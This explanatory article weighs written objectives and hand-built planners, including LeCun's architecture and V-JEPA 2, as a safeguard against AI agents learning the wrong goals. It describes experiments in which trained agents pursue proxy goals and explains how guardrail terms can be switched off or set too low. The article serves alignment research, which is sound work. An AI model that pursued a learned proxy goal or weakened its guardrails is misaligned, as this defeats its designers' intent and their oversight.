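# Written Objectives as a Safeguard Against Learned Goals in AI Agents

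## Why training a goal into a network can produce the wrong goal

A written objective is a goal, cost function or utility function that designers specify directly and an artificial agent uses to choose its actions. Many agents built with machine learning have none. Their designers reward good behaviour during training, and whatever goal the finished agent pursues is a by-product of a very large number of small adjustments to a neural network. Supporters of written objectives see them as a safeguard because training cannot produce the wrong goal if the goal is not learned through training.

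### The parts of an agent

Suppose an agent moves through a maze one square at a time. An *objective* assigns a score to outcomes, such as 1 for reaching a door and 0 for anything else. A *world model* is a learned component that predicts the result of taking an action in a given state, for example that a step left from a certain square ends at a wall. A *planner* is a hand-written search procedure that uses the world model to predict where candidate sequences of moves lead, then picks the sequence with the best predicted score (or the lowest predicted cost, which is the score with its sign reversed). Searching to the end of a long maze takes a lot of computation, so a planner may search only a few moves ahead and then rely on a *critic*, a learned estimate of the reward or cost still to come from a given state. A *policy* is a learned mapping from situations directly to actions, such as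 going left when the agent has a particular view of the maze, and it involves no search.

Few agents have all five. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture centred on a written objective and a planner. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which is trained by reward, often consists of a policy and a critic, and the critic is used only during training.

In outline, such an agent's policy starts training with random weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, so the agent wanders at first. A reward function scores what happens. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make moves more probable if they led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less probable if they led to less. After perhaps hundreds of millions of steps, training stops. From then on, the network takes in a view of the maze and outputs a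 move. The reward function plays no part in this computation, so deleting it would not change how the agent moves.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the general point that after training, a learned agent's actions no longer depend on the objective that shaped it. The objective used to train an agent and the objective it acts on are different things, even when the designer has only one in mind.

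An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it can observe its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, an expert bot accompanied it and visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent earned reward by following the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent's observations included its past reward, which was falling, yet it kept following the bot and collected repeated penalties. The reward was just another input to the network, and training with a reliable bot had presumably given the agent little occasion to change course in response to it.

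### Base objective and mesa-objective

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Planners and training algorithms both fit this definition. A training algorithm searches through possible weights, and the criterion it uses to choose among them is the *base objective*. This is expected reward in reinforcement learning and low prediction error in many other settings.

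A trained network might also fit the definition, if training produces weights that carry out a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* (from a word proposed as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to rank options is its *mesa-objective*. This objective results from training, and nobody writes it. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, which is the one designers specified. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the designers intended. Either can fail without the other. Designers may reward the right thing and still get an agent that pursues something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this possibility from "goal misspecification", where the objective itself is faulty.

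Human evolution is the usual illustration. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, and it produced brains that pursue food and company and sometimes decide against having children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy only and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Their argument rests on a two-level formula, which assumes for simplicity that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

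$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big],\qquad \text{where}\quad \pi_{\theta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy the network carries out with those weights. The right-hand expression describes a search inside the network, which picks the policy that does best on $O_{\text{mesa}}$, the objective that the weights encode. The left-hand expression describes training, which compares sets of weights by how well the resulting policies score on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective affects that score only through behaviour. Two networks with different mesa-objectives that behave identically in training therefore receive identical scores, and the base objective does not favour either.

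### A maze where all the doors are red

Hubinger and colleagues describe a toy case in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In the training mazes, every door is red and nothing else is. Rewarding the agent for reaching something red would therefore give the same reward on every path through every training maze. With the same random seed, training on either reward function would produce identical weights. More mazes of this kind would not help, because the two reward functions would match in those too.

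Now fix a test maze, with distances that the original example leaves open. A blue door stands 4 steps from the agent. A red object that is not a door stands 2 steps away in another direction. A network that ranks paths by whether they reach a door walks 4 steps and earns 1. A network that ranks them by whether they reach something red walks 2 steps the other way and earns 0. Both steer around walls equally well, and the first move already shows which of them is in the maze. (Other objectives fit the training mazes too. "Reach a red door" is one, and it gives no guidance here at all.)

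Something other than the reward must determine which of these a training run produces. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which a network is a weighted mixture of fixed policies and training changes only the weights $w_i$. If $r_i$ is the expected training reward of policy $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average over the mixture, the score behind each weight grows at the rate $w_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The weights of policies that earn less than the maximum shrink toward zero. Among policies that tie for the maximum, the one with the larger initial weight increases its lead. Suppose "go to red" begins at 0.35, "go to the door" begins at 0.30, both always earn 1, and the remaining policies earn nothing. Then $\bar r$ is 0.65 and the two rates are about 0.12 and 0.11, so "go to red" extends its small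 accidental lead even though the reward never favoured it. Real networks do not contain separate fixed policies, so the model illustrates a mechanism but does not predict the behaviour of any particular system.

The same researchers built a language model that comes close to the idealization. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised accuracy on A from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on B from 0.40 to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The researchers created this split deliberately, and they warn that natural failures may look quite different.

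Training may also fail to separate two goals even when the data could in principle distinguish them. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the press. But an agent that maximizes presses and one that maximizes light will both press as often as they can, so training that scores behaviour cannot favour one over the other.

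### Experiments with games and gridworlds

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in trained agents, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They adapted simple video games in which a program generates new levels, and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

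In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at collecting it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The two groups differ slightly on how completely the original agent ignores the coin. Shah and colleagues found that it earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, while Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't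 see it would.

The agent's policy and critic also learned different proxies, even though they were trained in the same run with the same reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images and found that they were high near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was in view. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

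The failure is subtler in Keys and Chests, because the proxy is a useful means to the real goal. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did best by collecting every key. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

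Shah and colleagues found something similar without changing the rules or the objects. Their monster gridworld is a 14-by-14 board that starts with 5 apples, 5 shields and 5 monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and colliding with a monster loses 1 point unless the agent carries a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn nothing. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are useful, and tested them on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The misgeneralization was partial, since the agents still ate apples, and agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly as intended. The case is awkward for designers because the agents'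 own success created the new conditions.

The last of the Langosco experiments is the closest to the red-door maze. An agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that such networks do not consistently favour colour over shape. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others that differed only in their random seed still chose the gem. They trace most of the effect to which colour channel of the image an agent had learned to use to detect its target, which is arbitrary.

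Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency using different objects and a different set-up. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, and shape tended to matter more than colour. Preferences learned in one stage of training also often persisted through a second stage with a different target. So nobody could predict from general principles whether the agent in the red-door maze will head for the door or for the red object. However, Brown and Young show that knowing the training history makes such choices considerably more predictable, at least in mazes this simple.

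### How much variety is enough

The remedy in most of these experiments was more varied training, but it is unclear how much variety is needed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training levels where the proxy and the true goal can conflict from levels where every best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the true goal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are of the conflicting kind, a policy that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. For example, if one maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red decoy, always going to red lowers the average score by at most 0.01, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may stop at that policy. The paper proves that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

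In their experiments, ordinary training did misgeneralize in two of three environments, one of them a remake of Keys and Chests, until about 10% of levels were of the conflicting kind. In the third environment, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun was not a general threshold.

Researchers also tested methods that seek out levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. An ideal version of this training provably avoids the problem. The practical versions helped in most cases, but one did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, where it estimated the best possible score badly. This approach assumes that designers can produce the conflicting levels and reward them correctly. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different approach, in which the agent kept learning in the test levels without receiving any reward information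 there.

### Learned goals and learned search

None of these agents has been shown to be a mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where a network is capable of carrying out the intended task in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

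In the red-door maze, one network might move the agent 2 steps to the red object because it searches through candidate paths internally and keeps the one that ends at something red. Another might contain only a rule that turns the agent toward the largest patch of red in view. The walk looks the same from outside, but only the first network is an optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues insist that being an optimizer depends on internal structure. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer because it does no searching.

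Consistent choices don't show that an agent is a mesa-optimizer either. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and used those scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often, with 89.73% accuracy on held-out pairs. This is evidence of orderly preferences, but the researchers fitted the scores to the agents' choices, and a network of fixed responses to shapes and colours could produce the same order. To demonstrate a mesa-optimizer, someone would have to find the candidate plans, and the criterion that ranks them, in the network's own computation.

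This matters for the case for written objectives because the agent that ran past the coin may never have searched for anything. A safeguard that only prevented learned search might not have changed that agent's behavior.

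## How an agent with a written objective chooses its actions

Supporters of written objectives want to prevent learned search and also to stop the learned policy from choosing actions. That way, a habit such as running to the right of every level cannot control the agent, whether or not the habit results from search. A planner chooses the actions instead, using a one-line rule.

### The planning rule

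Let $s_0$ be the agent's estimate of the present state and $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ a candidate sequence of $T$ actions. The world model predicts the state that follows the first action, then uses this prediction to work out the state after the second, and so on. The written objective assigns a cost $C$ to each predicted state, and the planner looks for the sequence with the smallest total:

$$(a_0^*,\dots,a_{T-1}^*)=\arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t),\qquad \text{where}\quad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

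The agent carries out only the first action, $a_0^*$, then observes the result and plans again. It replans because errors build up over a long chain of predictions, and a new observation gives the planner a fresh starting point. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces the use of predictive models in control back to the 1950s.

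In the test maze, such a planner starts 4 steps from a blue door and 2 steps from a red object in another direction. Each step adds a penalty of 1, reaching a door ends the episode, and the planner looks 10 steps ahead. With four possible moves at each step, there are $4^{10}$ sequences, about a million, so a computer can score all of them. The shortest route to the door has a total penalty of 4. Going to the red object and staying there has a penalty of 10, because the agent never reaches a door. Visiting the object, returning the same way and walking to the door has a penalty of 8. So the agent takes one step toward the door, plans again, finds a route with a penalty of 3, and continues until it arrives.

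Colour does not affect this choice. The world model may represent colour, and every door in its training mazes may have been red, but the agent does not rate a plan any better for ending at something red. If the agent's test for doors works on blue ones, as this example assumes, the training mazes do not influence what the agent pursues. Training on another ten thousand mazes with red doors could only change how well it predicts the effects of its moves.

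### LeCun's architecture

LeCun designed a whole agent around this rule while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He calls his paper a position paper and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work. His main contribution is a way of fitting them together.

A perception module estimates the present state from sensor readings, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. LeCun considers the world model the most complex part of the design and expects it to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. The world model predicts an abstract representation of a future video frame rather than every pixel, omitting unpredictable details such as the exact position of leaves beside a road. LeCun calls a network that learns this way a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA.

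The world model should also be able to predict several possible outcomes of one plan, so designers have to decide how the planner weighs them. Suppose a short route through the maze has a cost of 4 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise, while a longer route always has a cost of 6. The short route has the lower average cost, 5.6, but the longer one has the lower worst-case cost. LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) allows for planning by either standard. The designers therefore also write down how the agent should treat risk.

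The cost module has a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part, the *intrinsic cost*, takes a present or predicted state and returns a number that LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. For a robot, he suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery charge, as well as terms that make human company or praise attractive. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds a term for violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

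The learned half is the critic. If the planner in the maze could look only 3 steps ahead, every plan would have a cost of 3, and the written cost would not favor any direction. A critic could break the tie by estimating how many steps remain after the third. LeCun proposes training the critic by retrieving from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost the agent recorded some time later, then adjusting the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and that cost.

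The total cost is a weighted sum of the two halves:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

Here the $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are the written terms, the $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are the outputs of learned critics (TC stands for "trainable cost"), and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights. A module called the *configurator* sets the weights to suit the task and also adjusts the other modules. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to divide a complex task into subgoals.

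The last module, the *actor*, contains the planner. When the cost and the world model are smooth functions, the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the total cost, and use this to improve the whole sequence gradually. For discrete moves like those in the maze, it can use tree search or other standard methods. LeCun calls this kind of planning Mode-2. It occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for just one task at a time. The actor can therefore train a policy to imitate the planner's choices. In the faster Mode-1, this policy chooses the action without using the world model or the cost.

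For long tasks, LeCun stacks several planners. His lecture uses the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level minimizes the distance to Paris and plans to go to the airport. The distance to the airport then becomes the cost for the level below, which plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. Designers would write the top-level cost, but the planners would produce the intermediate ones.

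### Why the cost should not change

LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour. Designers can program the behaviour directly, write an objective, train a policy to copy an expert, or have the agent watch an expert and infer the expert's objective. He argues that writing an objective is simpler and more robust than programming behaviour. A programmed route of left, left, up, up fails if someone moves a wall into its path, whereas a planner can use the same objective to find a way around the wall.

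The intrinsic cost, in his words, "must be immutable and not subject to learning", and he rules out external modification as well. These restrictions are meant to keep the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting toward bad behaviour. Behaviour could collapse if training were able to lower the agent's cost by adjusting the cost function. The simplest solution would be a function that returns zero for every state, which would give the agent no reason to prefer any plan.

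LeCun worries that if the configurator could alter the intrinsic cost in complex ways, the agent's basic drives, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails, might become difficult to control. He suggests that adjusting the weights of its terms may be enough. But a weight of zero would switch a guardrail off, so the protection also depends on what the configurator can do.

Guardrails have a larger role in the 2024 lecture, where LeCun separates a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, from immutable guardrail objectives, which apply to every state along the predicted path. Suppose the 4-step route to the blue door crosses a wet floor and a dry route takes 6 steps. A guardrail that checked only the final state would miss the wet floor. If it checks the whole path and adds a penalty of 5, the direct route's total rises to 9 and the agent takes the dry route.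 With a penalty of 1, the total is only 5 and the agent walks across the wet floor. A guardrail that is one term in a sum can therefore fail if designers set its penalty too low.

LeCun concludes that agents of this kind would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the claim at a conference in Paris in February 2025, and the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* shows that he was contrasting them with large language models. His complaint about fine-tuning resembles the problem with the red-door mazes. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he argues that developers can fine-tune a language model on common questions but can never cover all the uncommon ones, where it may suddenly produce nonsense. (He is talking about wrong answers there, not dangerous actions.)

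LeCun's other recent statements support the safety claim less directly. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January, after he had left Meta, as saying that he could not imagine agentic systems that cannot predict the consequences of their actions. This is a case for world models, but an agent could have a world model without a written objective. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun, now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, said he expects people to remain in charge of AI systems that solve problems better than they do, because people will still tell the systems what to work on. This assumes that the systems will pursue the tasks they are given, which is what a written objective is supposed to ensure.

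*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay, adds that people could check a planner's explicit sequence of predicted states for catastrophic outcomes and block the plan before the agent moves. A policy produces nothing comparable to check. The essay acknowledges that someone would first have to decode the world model's representations. It also warns that if designers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might begin to act as a hidden policy, and the plan would no longer explain the agent's behaviour.

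### A robot arm with a picture as its goal

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner of this type that controls real robot arms. The researchers first trained a network to predict missing parts of videos, using a collection that included more than a million hours of internet footage. They then froze its encoder, which converts an image into a 16-by-16 grid of feature vectors, and trained a second network of about 300 million parameters to predict how those features change when a robot arm moves. They trained this second network on less than 62 hours of video of a table-top arm that people controlled remotely. The clips included both failures and successes, and the researchers used no information about the task, the outcome or any reward.

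To set the arm a task, someone supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder converts the picture into features $z_g$ and the current camera image into features $z_k$. The planner then searches for the actions that minimize

$$\big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\big\rVert_1$$

where $s_k$ is the current position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, $P$ gives the features that the second network predicts after $T$ actions, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. In words, the planner looks for actions that should make the scene resemble the picture.

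The planner begins with random action sequences, keeps those with the smallest predicted distance from the goal, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats the process several times. The arm carries out the first action, and the planner starts again with a new camera image. In tests where the arm only had to reach a location, the researchers also limited the planner to actions that would bring the hand no more than about 13 centimetres closer to the goal in a single step.

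According to the abstract, which Language Log reproduces, arms in two labs picked up and placed objects in this way, though the researchers had collected no training data from the robots there and had used no task-specific training or reward. The goal was not part of the training, and a new picture gives the arm a new task without changing any weights. Supporters of written objectives want this separation between goal and learning.

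However, the objective is simpler than LeCun's general formula because it scores only the final predicted state and has no guardrail terms. The experiments show that a planner can use learned predictions to pursue a goal people supply, but they do not test whether guardrails keep an agent safe.

These planners also remain unreliable at some tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier systems "promising yet still limited". *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which divides a scene into separate objects, reports an overall success rate of 86.1% on robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the system above. For placing an object, the rates were 76.7% and zero. Replacing V-JEPA 2.1's predictor with a better one raised its overall rate to 58.3%, so many of its failures seem to have come from poor predictions. These would be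 failures of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

The learned part of such systems is growing quickly. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a predictor with 8 billion parameters, more than 25 times the size of the one in V-JEPA 2, and finds regular relationships between training compute and prediction quality. A written objective can stay as short as the formula above while the network that supplies its inputs becomes far larger and harder to examine.

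### The argument in five premises

As an argument about inner alignment, the case for written objectives can be put like this:

1. A goal that training produced can misdirect an agent only if it influences the agent's choice of actions.
2. The planner alone selects actions.
3. The planner ranks action sequences by their predicted cost and by nothing else.
4. The objective that determines those costs is fully written, and training changes no part of it.
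5. All the other parts only predict, and training selects them for accuracy.

Therefore, no goal that training produced decides what the agent pursues.

Predictions influence the choice of actions, since the planner has nothing else to go on when it compares plans. The word "only" in the fifth premise therefore has to mean that they do so just by showing where each plan leads, without determining which outcome the planner aims for. The training of V-JEPA 2's predictor gives this some support, because it compares each prediction with what the camera recorded next and doesn't reward predictions for leading the planner toward a particular outcome.

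LeCun's architecture does not satisfy all five premises. In Mode-1, a learned policy selects the actions. In Mode-2, the total cost includes the critic's estimates. LeCun notes that his design differs from classical control because both the world model and the cost function are learned. The configurator would also have to learn how to set the weights in the cost. V-JEPA 2 comes closer, since its planner selects every action and uses no critic, but the planner minimizes a distance between features produced by a trained encoder.

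An agent that met every premise would look more like a conventional industrial controller. It would plan every action, look far enough ahead to do without a critic, and calculate its cost from quantities that need no learned interpretation, such as a battery's charge or a joint's position. Supporters can reply that LeCun's departures from these premises are harmless. The critic, for instance, is only supposed to estimate the written cost. But whether it does so depends on how well its training carries over to new situations, which the architecture alone does not guarantee.

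### Specifying an objective or training one

Hubinger and colleagues considered a similar safeguard in 2019, and their claim is more cautious than LeCun's. If designers build the search into an agent, they suggest, it may become possible to specify the agent's objective directly or to train it directly. (They also suggest that built-in search could reduce the incentive for a network to learn its own, which is a separate claim.)

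Designers could train the objective directly by training one component to predict reward and hard-coding a planner to search for plans with high predicted reward. The advantage is that training scores the component on its predictions, even where a bad prediction would happen to produce good behaviour. In the earlier example of the button and the delayed lamp, scoring behaviour could not distinguish a goal of pressing the button from a goal of having light. But a component that expects reward at the moment of each press is ten seconds early every time, and training can correct that error.

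Hubinger and colleagues caution that training data still do not determine what a learned model of the objective will predict in situations unlike those in training. If that model learned to predict reward from redness, no maze with a red door would expose the error, and in the test maze even a flawless planner would head for the red object. They therefore conclude that the approach does not guarantee alignment by itself.

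The caveat applies to a trained objective. It does not apply to the written door test in the maze, because that test does not come from the training mazes. A built-in planner therefore offers this protection only when designers can write down what it should pursue.

### Mistakes in the written objective

Even if all five premises hold, the argument shows only that the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote. Outer alignment remains unsolved, because the designers may have written the wrong objective. The objective in the maze counts steps and doors. Without a guardrail, it gives the agent no reason to avoid a wet floor, and it counts a door to a lift shaft the same as a door to an office. A better planner makes such omissions more serious, because it examines more plans and is more likely to find one that scores well but that the designers never considered.

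Steve Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or concerned for human welfare.

People can read a written objective before they run the agent, whereas Langosco and colleagues had to infer what their CoinRun agent pursued from its behaviour in altered levels. Correcting a mistake afterwards may be harder, because LeCun's rule against modifying the intrinsic cost would also preserve a faulty one. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that people could then change the agent's motivations only through the configurator, the module LeCun has specified least.

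## Whether built-in search stops a network from learning its own

Supporters of built-in planners also argue that if designers supply the search, training is unlikely to produce a second one inside a neural network, and a network that does not search has no mesa-objective to go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the learned parts would gain less from searching, and less still if the programmed search were stronger, but they don't claim that the gain would fall to zero.

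In the comments on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, one reader thought additional optimizers were unlikely to appear in LeCun's architecture because the whole system is already an optimizer. This reader argued that training arrives at search because search beats the alternatives, and saw no source of selection pressure for another optimizer. Someone else replied that the pressure comes from the modules, since each has to optimize something to do its own job.

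The reply is partly convincing when a module's job differs from the planner's. For instance, the critic could accurately estimate how many steps remain in an unfamiliar, winding maze only by finding a route, or something close to one, beyond the point where the planner stopped searching. So even if a built-in planner makes it unnecessary for a network to duplicate the planner's search, the network could still benefit from learning to search for other purposes.

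### Conditions that favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues measure search in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. The maze planner that picks one of $4^{10}$ action sequences supplies 20 bits, because $4^{10}=2^{20}$. They hypothesize that performing consistently well in an environment takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's weights, or the network can supply them by searching each time it runs. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours supplying the bits in advance, as a collection of well-tuned rules.

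Search is more useful when tasks are diverse. A few rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing by searching. In chess, most positions are new, and a rule fixed during training has to work in all of them, while a search only has to find a good move in the current position. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess and Go programs of the time combined a programmed tree search with learned heuristics. They add that an ordinary network trained to play chess well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

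Another condition is pressure toward compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a general method for finding paths can be much simpler than a list of every turn in a long maze. A network might therefore learn to search even if it trained on only one maze. Predicting people may have a similar effect, because people plan, and a network that has learned to reason about planning may be able to use the same methods to make its own plans.

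The network also has to be capable of search. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for each input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however diverse the task. Large networks can represent more algorithms, and a network with memory can save partial results and continue working on them at the next step. A penalty on computing time instead favors rules worked out in advance. Training improves networks in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

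These considerations are theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no experimental examples, partly because researchers could see little of what happens inside a network and partly because "optimizer" has no precise, general definition.

### A toy model of the trade-off

They do give a small model of the argument from diversity. Training has a fixed budget and can spend it either on tuning the network for particular situations or on building a search that works in all of them. The best amount of learned search is

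$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right],\qquad \text{subject to}\quad P-f(x)\ge 0$$

Here $N$ is the number of situations in the environment, each assumed to require a completely different policy. $P$ is the total optimization power of training in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. $x$ is the number of bits that the trained network supplies by searching in each situation. $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ needed to produce a network capable of that much search. $\arg\max_x$ means the value of $x$ that makes the bracketed expression largest, and $x^*$ is that value.

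The search uses $f(x)$ of the $P$ bits available to training, which leaves $P-f(x)$ bits for tuning. Training has to divide these among $N$ situations, so each gets $(P-f(x))/N$. The search does not have to be divided, because the network can use all of it in any situation. The constraint means that training cannot use more than $P$ bits in total.

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. Suppose that $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)=x^2$, so that every additional bit of learned search costs more than the one before. The bracket stops rising when $2x/N=1$, which gives $x^*=N/2$. With 10 situations, $x^*$ is 5, and each situation receives 97.5 bits of tuning and 5 of search. With 40 situations, $x^*$ is 20. Each situation then receives only 15 bits of tuning, and search supplies more than half of the total of 35. Without any learned search the total would be 25. (At about 63 situations, the search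 uses up the whole budget and $x^*$ stops growing.)

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on many simplifying assumptions. One is that a search is equally hard to build however many situations there are.

### Adding a planner to the model

The paper doesn't extend the model to built-in search, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose designers add a planner that supplies $h$ bits in every situation at no cost to training. The bracket becomes

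$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x+h$$

Since $h$ does not depend on $x$, it raises the total by the same amount for every value of $x$ and does not change the best value. With 40 situations and a planner that supplies 15 bits, the total rises from 35 to 50, but $x^*$ is still 20. The learned search still adds 10 bits, because the total would be 40 without it. In this model, a built-in planner does not make training favor less learned search.

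The model gives the result that Hubinger and colleagues suggest only if search has diminishing returns. Suppose that search in a situation is useless beyond a combined 25 bits from the planner and the network. With no planner, $x^*$ is still 20, which is below the limit. A planner that supplies 15 bits leaves room for only 10 more, so $x^*$ falls to 10. A planner that supplies 25 bits or more reduces $x^*$ to zero.

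Even without such a limit, the planner has a weaker effect if an agent's score levels off as its total number of bits rises. The planner leaves $x^*$ at 20 but reduces how much the network gains in score by searching. A penalty on computing time might then outweigh that gain.

The claim therefore depends on whether the planner and the network would be searching for the same thing, and on how soon further search stops helping. The model cannot settle either point. It also treats the agent as a single learner with a single score, whereas LeCun's critic and world model would each have their own training score. A planner that chooses better actions does not automatically improve a critic's estimates, so $h$ might not appear in the critic's training score. The reply in the comments made roughly this point.

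### Sokoban networks without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), with no programmed planner or separate world model. Its designers chose a flexible architecture and relied on standard reinforcement learning to produce planning.

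The DRC meets several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list. It carries memory from one move to the next, and in the most studied version, its three layers run three times before each move. Its training levels are also diverse. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a DRC on 900,000 levels.

They report that the network solves 4.7% more levels if it has to stand still for the first six steps. The extra computation would help a network that searches, but it might also help one that applies rules over several passes to reach an answer. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to tell which kind it was.

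In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the activations contained information about the agent's later moves.

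Together, the predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately. The network extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

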